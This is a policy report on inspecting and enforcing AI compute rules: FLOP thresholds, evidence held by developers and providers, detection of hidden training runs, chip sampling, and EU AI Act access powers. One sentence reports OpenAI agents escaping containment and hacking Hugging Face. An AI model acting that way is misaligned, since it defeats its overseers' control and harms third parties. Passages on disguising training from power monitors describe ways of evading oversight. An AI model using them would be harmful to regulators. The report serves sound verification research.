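# Inspection powers and sanctions designation for AI compute rules: access, enforcement and due process

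## What is AI compute compliance, and what can an enforcer do?

AI compute compliance means obeying legal rules about the computing power used for artificial intelligence, and being able to show an official that one has obeyed them. *Compute* is the computing work that trains or runs an AI model, or the chips that do it. A model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train a model, the developer feeds it text and other data and repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the output improves. Engineers count the work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The compute thresholds in current law, above which a duty begins, are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

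Runs of that size need tens of thousands of specialised AI chips wired together in a datacentre. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. Compute providers run datacentres and rent out their computing power. Some companies are both, which matters a lot for enforcement.

Lawmakers could have regulated data or algorithms instead of compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for preferring compute: training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them; governments can keep chips from particular buyers; and operations can be counted. The last reason is weaker than it appears.

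### Who holds the evidence

The developer holds nearly all the information about how it uses compute. Its logs record what it trained, on which data, for how long and with what test results. Only the developer knows how it divides its chips between training, experiments and serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of that division for one company and includes a promise to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. The arrangement is voluntary, so a regulator could not count on it in a dispute.

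Compute providers hold a less detailed but more independent record. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) argues that billing and basic hardware data, which providers mostly collect already, can probably show whether a customer's job is large-scale training and how much compute it has used. Providers cannot see what data went into the model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Each provider also sees only its own machines, so if a customer splits a training run between two providers, each holds only part of the record. If a developer uses its own datacentre, no outside provider has any record of the run. The paper proposes treating in-house datacentres as providers too, so that a company could not avoid the rules by calling its usage internal.

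The regulator starts with whatever the company reports, while chip sellers know what they shipped and to whom, and electricity suppliers know how much power a site draws. Ansari compared the EU and UK approaches with the revoked 2023 US executive order and found that all three relied on self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

### Four kinds of rule

Reporting duties are the lightest. A developer whose training run crosses a compute threshold must disclose certain information to the government or the public. The main American example, California's SB 53, covers "frontier developers", which the National Law Review describes as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, these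 larger companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a transparency report for each released model, while developers that meet only the compute test must provide a high-level report. The bill sets no standard that the disclosures must meet. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's, and the proposed FRONTIER Act would set a federal threshold.

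Licences and safety duties go further than disclosure rules because they require the developer to get permission or take action. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. California may move in the same direction. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

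Bans forbid a run, and caps limit its size. The same recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that a bill presented by State Senator Josh Becker on 7 December 2026 would limit the computing resources organisations can use. Caps are much harder to enforce than reporting rules. A regulator can still act on a missing report a year later, but the harm a cap is meant to prevent may be complete on the day the run ends, so somebody has to notice the breach during the run.

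Export controls govern where chips go and who uses them, and restrictions on remote access apply the same idea to computing power rented over a network. An enforcer can prove a breach by showing that a controlled chip, or the use of one, reached the wrong party without a licence, without having to count the operations in a training run. Ansari objects that these controls depend on checking end use after the sale and detecting diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either.

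### Counting the operations in a training run

For the other kinds of rule, somebody usually has to do a sum. The total is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the share of that peak the run really achieves (its utilisation), times the seconds it lasts. Take 50,000 chips with a peak of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about the speed of an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers, at 40% utilisation for 60 days:

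50,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.40 × (60 × 86,400) ≈ 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP

The run crosses 10^26 on its 59th day. A developer who stopped it two days early would stay below that threshold and have practically the same model.

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, a 20% error in any one of them produces a 20% error in the answer. But some inputs are easier to check than others.

| Input | Who could check it from outside | If the true value were | The total would be |
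|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 chips | The provider, from allocation records; partly the chip seller | 40,000 | 8.2 × 10^25 |
| 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s each | Anyone with the maker's data sheet who knows the chip and the number format | 2.0 × 10^15 (8-bit numbers) | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| 40% utilisation | Hardly anyone without the developer's logs or readings from the chips | 30% | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| 60 days | The provider, from billing; roughly, the electricity supplier | 75 days | 1.3 × 10^26 |

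Errors also compound. If an outsider's figures for chips, utilisation and days could each be a fifth too high or too low, the true total could be anywhere between about 5 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26, which is too wide a range to show whether a company has crossed 10^26. Number format is a worse problem, because changing it doubles the count with the same chips over the same number of days, and the provider's bill would look the same.

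Total training compute can also be estimated from the model instead of the hardware. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data, but frontier developers tend to keep both the parameter and token counts secret. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After Anthropic released new information in December 2026, he revised these guesses to 450 billion and 60, which gives about 7 × 10^25. He also changed his assumption from 8-bit to 16-bit training and halved his hardware estimate from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. A careful outsider working from public evidence had therefore probably overestimated the compute by a factor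 of four, which put the models on the wrong side of the legal threshold.

### The trouble with starting at 10^26

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan also disclosed there that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Anthropic staff later confirmed that the figure includes training after pretraining, according to backslashN.

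This is awkward for a regulator whose powers start at 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic is probably still covered by California's SB 53, because the law's definition applies to the developer and one training run above the threshold is enough. "Most" leaves room for such a run, and Nesov thinks the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, did use more than 10^26 FLOP. But a duty that applied model by model would not cover most of a leading company's releases for the year. And a newer company that reached the same capability with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and never trained anything bigger, would not be a frontier developer under SB 53.

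Critics used to worry that a fixed compute threshold would cover more and more ordinary models, because training compute had been doubling about every six months. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 for that reason. On Kaplan's figures, that change would have taken most of the 2026 Claude models out of the presumption of systemic risk. A fixed threshold also doesn't account for better algorithms, which let developers get more from each operation. California can't adjust its threshold quickly, because a state department may only recommend changes and the Legislature has to pass them. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that an earlier draft of the law let the attorney general redefine the key terms by rule.

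A threshold is also circular when the power to investigate depends on it. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^25 and the regulator suspects 1.2 × 10^26. The regulator needs the logs to find out, but it can demand them only if the true figure is at least 10^26. The solution is to let the regulator ask questions well below the point where the heavy duties start. Ansari describes one version, in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at any code. Many more companies would have to answer questions under a lower threshold, since the cluster in the example passes 10^25 in under six days and one a tenth its size would do so in two months.

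A rule can also use spending as its trigger instead of compute. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that applies to developers that spent at least $100 million over the past year, including at least $5 million on a single model. A leading developer would find it hard to stay below those thresholds. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the example run costs about $144 million, so that quarter's spending would pay for nearly seventy such runs. Another advantage of a spending trigger is that companies already keep accounts for other reasons, and auditors read them.

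OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies hold themselves to common limits based partly on pretraining loss. But Kaplan points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems, so a company could make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

Triggers based on harm can fail too. When OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California's position was that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Compute is a poor choice for the only trigger, but it is probably still worth keeping as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before a run begins, without waiting for damage.

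It is unclear how much this weakens a ban or an international cap. backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because clusters too small to monitor may now be enough. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that matching Fable 5.0 would take about 10^26 FLOP even with this year's better methods. Both arguments rely on the kind of estimate that had just turned out wrong.

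### The powers, from a letter to a listing

An enforcer needs ways to find out what happened and to act on it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the bargain in California's law, under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies get the means to check the claims. The means of checking and punishing are listed below, roughly in order of intrusiveness.

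In an information request, an official asks a company for documents or answers. The request may be voluntary or binding, and the company does the searching. A subpoena is a formal legal demand for documents or testimony, and a court can enforce it if the company refuses. In both cases, the official sees what the company hands over.

In an evaluation, the official or an appointed expert tests the model itself. In the UK this happens by agreement with developers, while the EU's AI Office can demand access. Testing can show what a model can do, but it is a poor way to learn how many chips trained it. For that the enforcer needs an inspection, which is an examination of premises, equipment or records, on site or remotely. Sealing temporarily closes a room, a cabinet or a set of servers so that nobody can alter the evidence. Competition authorities seal offices during raids, but sealing a server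 may also affect an unrelated customer who was using it.

A stop order requires the company to halt a training run or shut down a model. California's recommendations would give the state that authority in an emergency and would require developers to have verified procedures for carrying out such an order. An order can also go to the compute provider, since Heim and colleagues note that providers can cut off a customer's access. This may be more dependable if the developer is uncooperative or has lost control of the system.

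The order is only approximate, because a stop order can cost a company more than any fine, and an enforcer facing an emergency would not begin with a letter. Fines are the familiar penalty, but at present they can be small relative to the companies fined. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. By You's figures, Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about 13 minutes.

Designation, which comes last, is a formal decision to put a named company or person on a list that carries legal restrictions. Exports to foreign parties on the US Entity List, for example, require a licence. A company that has paid a fine for a past breach can go on buying chips and signing contracts as before, whereas a designation restricts what others may sell to the company or do with it until the government removes its name.

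## What must an inspector see to detect a breach?

Before a regulator can fine a company or put it on a sanctions list, it needs evidence that the company broke a rule. Suppose a company declares a site with 50,000 AI chips and says it uses them only for *inference* (running finished models for customers). The declaration could be false because the company is training a model there, because it has moved chips in or out and the count is wrong, or because it has a second datacentre that it hasn't mentioned. Each breach leaves different evidence, and an inspector needs different legal powers to get it.

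### A hidden training run at a declared site

The obvious records to request are the company's own logs and its checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. A regulator can use an information request to get the logs and check whether the declared jobs account for all the chips' time. The site has 72 million chip-hours in 60 days. If the declared jobs add up to only 90% of that, the other 7.2 million chip-hours are enough for a run of about 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, at the same speed and utilisation as before. A gap of that size can look like an ordinary bookkeeping error.

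Logs are a problematic source of evidence because the company writes them. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) think that datacentre inspections will probably reveal unauthorised training only if the chips keep their own activity logs. Nvidia's H100 has counters for operations, memory use and power, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering a hostile operator because they exist for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and another four years to get them into enough datacentres.

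In the meantime an inspector can measure electricity use. About once a second during training, thousands of chips calculate together, which draws a lot of power, and then exchange results, which draws less. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm through a meter on a datacentre's supply, even when the rhythm drifts. In simulations it detected at least 96% of the training runs that the operator made no effort to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding training. The most effective, varying the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree, concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs. Small test models trained this way also needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same loss.

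All of that comes from simulated data, and other loads with a similar cycle would set off the detector too. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so a regulator would need the authority to install one and could not use electricity bills instead.

Measuring closer to the chip gives a more specific answer. Kimpson (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026) clamped a probe to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a statistical model only to permitted work (inference and idling), so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Run continuously, it found all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

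But the method depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training, a minute and a half's worth, to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one of the hidden runs altogether. It still flagged undisguised training and raised no alarms on permitted work, so a simple test would have suggested that it was working. The inspector therefore has to control what the chips run during the recording, rather than accept a file afterwards. Kimpson also tested only one chip running a small model, which is far from a site of 50,000 chips, and did not test an operator who tunes the disguise to evade the detector.

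A power reading can show that somebody trained a model, but not which model or on what data. To find that out, the inspector needs access to the workload. One method is to rerun a randomly chosen stretch of training from a checkpoint, on chips the inspector trusts, and see whether the result roughly matches the next checkpoint. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a developer might be able to fake results it never computed. Rerunning also tests only the jobs that the company has disclosed, so it can't replace power readings. Network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between servers, might also expose undisclosed jobs. But manufacturers would have to redesign proprietary hardware before inspectors could capture all the traffic between chips.

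Staff may know about a training run that the records omit. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret run on that scale would involve many people. The inspector would have to choose whom to interview and speak to them without their managers present. Interviews will probably become less useful as AI takes over more of the engineering work.

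### Missing or extra chips

An inspector who suspects that chips have gone missing doesn't have to read 50,000 serial numbers. If 1% of the chips depart from the declaration, each random check has a 99% chance of landing on a chip that is in order. The chance that 300 checks all do so is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So the chance of finding at least one discrepancy is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The number of checks an inspector needs depends on the share of chips that are wrong and hardly at all on the size of the site, so 300 checks would work about as well for 5 million chips. If 0.1% of the chips are wrong, or 50 at this site, 300 checks have only a 26% chance of finding at least one, and the inspector needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

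A share that small may not be worth detecting, at least under a rule with a high threshold. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 8,000 H100s running for a year. If the company had removed that many from the site, 16% of its chips would be missing, and 18 checks would reveal this with 95% probability. The company could instead take 1% of the chips from each of 16 similar sites, but 300 checks spread at random over all 16 would be as likely to reveal the removal as 300 checks at one site.

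Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how the visits might work. To find missing chips, the inspector picks serial numbers from the company's list and asks to see those chips. To find extra ones, the inspector picks chips from the racks and looks for them on the list. Extra chips may also be in a room that supposedly holds none, so the inspector needs floor plans and access to the whole building. Somebody also has to watch the exits in case staff move equipment during the visit. Baker also suggests requiring sites to keep chips for a minimum period after delivery, so that an operator can't explain a missing chip by claiming it has just left the site.

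The inspector has to choose the sample, because the 95% figure is not valid if the company picks the 300 chips. A mismatch warrants follow-up but does not prove a breach, since chips break and clerks make mistakes. The mildest response that Baker and colleagues list is a request for clarification. Closer investigation, temporary pauses and partial penalties are more burdensome.

Sampling does not detect false logs on genuine chips. All 50,000 chips could be in the right racks with the right serial numbers, and the company could still have trained a model on them and deleted the record. Reading a serial number also doesn't show whether somebody has altered the chip. The same sampling arithmetic applies to a search for tampering, but each check takes a chip out of service and may destroy it. At $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, destroying 300 would cost $9 million.

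Other records can help show where missing chips went. If sellers have to report serial numbers and buyers have to report resales, the inspector can follow a chip from one owner to the next. Inspectors can also get evidence of a chip's location by having it answer signals from servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. But Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, caution that current chips probably aren't secure enough to stop an owner from tampering with them to fake their location.

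### A datacentre that nobody declared

Sampling at declared sites will not find chips that were never listed. To find a hidden datacentre, an inspector has to start by looking from outside, and how much is visible depends on the datacentre's size.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites reliably detect datacentres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. A datacentre of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. A datacentre with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The classifier behind the 10-megawatt figure recognised every larger datacentre in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is thin evidence for an exact cut-off, and intelligence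 agencies may do better. Scher and Thiergart write that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI datacentres from other kinds.

This leaves a large gap, because 5,000 H100s can pass 10^25 FLOP in two months. The 10-megawatt figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site could support training with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, though only under demanding conditions. Satellites and supply-chain checks would probably expose the construction, but the finished site would be much harder to find.

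Sales records can narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But its catalogue of large datacentres covers buildings that hold only 15% of the chips. Investigators could probably trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave something like a million chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI worked from public sources, so a regulator that could demand records from chip makers, server assemblers and suppliers of cooling equipment ought to get further.

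Builders, suppliers and local residents may also come forward, especially if they could be rewarded for it. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions that result from their information. In one case against Merrill Lynch, three whistleblowers received $83 million.

A tip is of limited use unless the inspector is allowed to enter a building that isn't on the company's list. Baker notes that tips from intelligence agencies, rather than routine visits, led nuclear inspectors to most of the secret facilities they investigated.

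### What is usable now

Baker and colleagues organise the methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. If states fully built any one layer, it could verify compliance on its own, so building several would provide a backup. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that the layers based on people needed little preparation, although their reliability is unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. They expected that cheats could get around the technical layers until research had advanced substantially. Kimpson has since done some of this research for the sensor layer, but only on one chip and in simulations.

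Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The deployable group includes cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring and physical inspection. Secure on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training still require research and development. The methods available today therefore mostly show where chips are and how heavily they are used, while methods that would show what the chips computed are the least mature.

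Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, ask instead how much confidence an outside audit of an AI company can give. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Typical access | Ready when (estimate from January 2026) | Rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks of querying the model; limited internal documents | Already | $300,000–600,000 | Undisclosed training runs; any deliberate concealment |
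| AAL-2 | Months; samples of training logs, compute allocation records, staff interviews | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years; all models, detailed logs, continuous monitoring | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year | Compromised monitoring equipment or chips; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; short-notice visits, hardware testing, whistleblower bounties | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new evasion techniques |

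The 2027 dates depended on significant investment beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. But an auditor at that level assumes the company is not actively deceiving anyone, so the audit is poorly suited to finding the hidden run in the example.

Brundage and colleagues include short-notice physical inspection with hardware testing only at AAL-4 of their framework, a level they call infeasible today. Ansari cites the framework but rates physical inspection as deployable. Both judgements can be right because they are about different things. Ansari is rating the visit itself, and an official can walk into a datacentre, count racks and read serial numbers with no new technology. Brundage and colleagues are rating whether inspectors can establish that a company has not cheated, even if it is rich and determined. A visit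 can support that conclusion only when combined with logs that nobody can secretly alter, chips that can prove what software they run, and independent teams to check the results. Legislators could therefore authorise surprise visits now and get good evidence about which chips a company has, but much weaker evidence about what it computes with them.

### Periodic visits, surprise visits and continuous presence

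A scheduled annual visit works for checking things that change slowly, such as the layout of a building or the way a company makes safety decisions. It is nearly useless for detecting a 60-day training run, which the company can start the day after the inspectors leave.

Surprise visits improve the odds of detecting a breach. If inspectors come at random times, four times a year on average, there is about a 48% chance that at least one visit falls within a given 60-day training run. With twelve visits a year, the chance is 86%. These figures assume that the inspectors notice the run once they arrive, but they may not, because an operator can stop a job while they are still at the gate. Moving 8,000 chips back into place takes much longer, so short-notice visits are better at catching missing chips than hidden training, unless a meter has been recording all along.

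Continuous presence would close most of that gap, but staffing one post around the clock takes at least five people. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 datacentres above 10 megawatts worldwide, so a permanent post at each would require roughly 1,700 to 6,600 inspectors. Cameras and sealed meters could do much of the same work for less money, and the monitor in Kimpson's experiment reacted within seconds. Someone would still have to check that the operator hasn't tampered with the equipment. A sensible approach would probably combine continuous measurement with occasional surprise visits, and keep inspectors on site only where the measurements are inconsistent.

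### What the inspections would cost

In 2023 Baker compared the likely burden of inspecting AI chips with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The IAEA was making about 2,900 field inspections a year and, by his estimate, examining 140,000 items. For AI he assumed a world with 2.5 billion chips, deliberately far more than existed, and a violation that needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would then have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching it. He concluded that direct inspection costs would be lower than the IAEA's or roughly similar (less than ten times larger), but stressed that his approximations were extremely rough.

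His formula is the sampling calculation turned round. If *N* is the number of chips in the world, *M* the number a violation needs and *p* the desired chance of detection, then

checks needed = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

Using the current figure of 20.2 million chips instead of 2.5 billion reduces the number of checks needed to between about 460 and 4,650 a year. Baker assumed one round of checks a year, which is too slow to catch a short training run. To catch a diversion of 50,000 chips for 60 days, inspectors would need a round of about 930 checks every 60 days, or some 5,600 a year, which is still only 4% of the IAEA's 140,000 items.

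Baker also assumed that each check would put 100 chips out of use for a day. At $2 per chip-hour, 4,650 checks would cost the industry about $22 million a year in lost computing, which is trivial compared with what the leading companies spend.

A low threshold could make inspection expensive, even though the sampling is cheap, because it would cover many more sites. An estimated 335 to 1,325 datacentres exceed 10 megawatts, and the IAEA's total of 2,900 inspections a year would allow two to nine visits to each. That estimate is three years old and was probably too low even then, although it also includes many datacentres that do no AI work. Between 10,000 and 30,000 datacentres exceed 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, and visiting each once a year would take three to ten times as many inspections as the IAEA makes.

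Baker's conclusion still holds with the newer numbers for large sites, provided inspectors have a list of all 20.2 million chips from which to sample at random. Nobody has a complete list. His estimate covers inspecting the chips but not the research that would make their logs trustworthy.

### The minimum set of powers

If a regulator wants to detect all three breaches, the technical evidence implies that it needs at least the power to:

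- require chip sellers, compute providers and site operators to report serial numbers, transfers and chip-hours, including below the threshold where heavier duties begin;
- enter declared sites at short notice, see every room, and choose which chips to check or take away for testing;
- install sealed meters and supervise the recording of permitted work;
- obtain logs and checkpoints, and rerun a sample of the work on trusted chips;
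- interview staff in private, and protect and reward whistleblowers;
- enter premises that nobody has declared, when there is specific evidence of a hidden datacentre.

A regulator could not safely replace any of these with more of another, because better logs won't reveal a secret building and a complete register of chips won't show what they computed. But a regulator may not need all of them all the time. Ansari argues that against commercial companies the aim should be to make cheating more expensive than complying, whereas a hostile state calls for methods that leave evidence of tampering. A national regulator dealing with a company can rely on penalties for false statements and on the company's fear that its employees will report it. It might start with records and surprise visits, and install meters only where these turn up discrepancies.

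Entry to undeclared premises is probably the most intrusive power on the list and the hardest to do without. If inspectors may visit only declared sites, a company can avoid inspection of a building by not declaring it.

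## What access can regulators outside the United States already demand?

The European Union has the broadest powers in force. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose AI model, test the model, order it off the market and fine the company. Since the summer of 2026, its officials have also been able to enter some companies' premises, but only under the Act's separate powers over products built on these models.

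Only the European Commission can enforce the EU AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. Article 88, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, requires it to give this work to the AI Office. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended Article 2, under which the Act applies to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. US companies that do so therefore have to answer the same questions as EU companies.

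### Documents, tests, recalls and fines

An investigation normally begins with a request for information. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that developers have to keep, plus any additional information it needs to assess compliance. That probably includes training logs and records of how a company allocated its chips, provided they are relevant to a duty under the Act. A count of the FLOP used in training is relevant because the presumption of systemic risk depends on it. The power also applies to general-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission doesn't have to show that a model exceeds the threshold before asking how much compute it used.

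The Commission can send an Article 91 request only to the model's developer, not to the compute providers and chip sellers whose records are more independent.

If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model. *Article 92* also allows tests to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of outside experts who advise the AI Office. The European Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing, and it can request access through an API (a connection that lets software send queries to the model) or other technical means, including source code.

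*Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk revealed by an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that a developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding, much as it does in competition cases. None of these powers clearly allows the Commission to stop a training run. A request to reduce risk might allow it, but only after an evaluation had given serious grounds for concern, and a 60-day run could be over by then.

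Published accounts disagree about the fine for refusing access. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% of worldwide annual turnover or €7.5 million for developers that ignore an information request or block an evaluation, compared with 3% or €15 million for other breaches. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets a single maximum of 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request, supplying misleading information, failing to carry out a measure or denying access to a model. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently. The €15 million figure is the higher of the two only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph estimates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover would be more than €9 billion.

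Under the correct figure, a company has less to gain by refusing. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion has logs that would prove a serious breach. If the ceiling for refusing were 1%, the company would risk a fine of up to €200 million by withholding the logs and up to €600 million by handing them over. With a single ceiling of 3%, the maximum is €600 million either way. Refusing might still lead to a lower fine, because the Commission has to consider the gravity of a breach when it sets a fine, and it would struggle to show how grave the breach was without the evidence.

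Article 101 also has no clear provision for a daily penalty, the usual way to make an unwilling company hand over its files. The passage on setting amounts mentions a "periodic penalty payment", but the article only empowers the Commission to impose fines. The Commission can take the duration of a refusal into account, so a longer refusal should lead to a larger fine.

### Access at the level of an employee

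The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) broadly interprets the open-ended phrase "further appropriate technical means" in Article 92. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. It may also demand every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and may go beyond that.

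The Commission must adopt a decision specifying what it wants, by what means and by when. It can set minimum standards for speed and capacity, so a developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow to run the tests. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede it. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

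This is the closest the EU comes to inspecting a model developer's computers, and it applies wherever they are. But the regulation refers to the infrastructure *hosting* the model, which a developer could argue means the servers that now run it, not the cluster that trained it. Weights and source code would also reveal little about total compute beyond the rough estimate from parameters and training tokens.

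Under the same regulation, if the Commission thinks a developer has broken the rules, it sends the company preliminary findings, and the company gets at least 21 days to answer in writing. The answer may run to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each (roughly 35,000 to 40,000 words), excluding annexes of evidence. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

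A company can see the Commission's file only after it has received the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets redacted. Only a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the rest of the file, which they get unredacted. They may not be employees of the company or show the documents to its employees. The engineers best placed to spot a mistake in an evaluation may therefore be unable to read all the evidence. The Commission restricts access because a file can contain the secrets of other companies that supplied documents, including competitors.

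In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so if there is a prima facie case that the developer has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

### What the industry asked for

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, objected to much of this while it was still a draft. The table compares the demands in CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) with the regulation the Commission adopted three months later.

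| Draft, as CCIA Europe described it | What CCIA Europe wanted | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| At least 14 days to answer preliminary findings | At least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days; a company can ask for more |
| 50-page limit | A waiver for well-reasoned requests | 50 pages, with no provision for a waiver |
| One week to object before the Commission discloses material that a company calls secret | Extensions where the documents are many or complex | One week |
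| Interim measures before proceedings open | Removal, or at least a right to be heard and evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk | Kept, without either safeguard |
| Access up to employee level | API access first, and model access only as a last resort | Kept; access must suit the evaluation's purpose |
| No formal way to object to an expert | A right to object on objective grounds | Companies may submit reasoned observations, and the Commission may dismiss an expert if they prove their case |
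| Commission decides how it will receive live data | Removal, or consultation with the company | Commission may invite the company to suggest other methods |

CCIA Europe had the most success on the issue of experts and got half of what it wanted on the deadline. It lost on employee-level access and interim measures, the two powers that would hurt a developer most.

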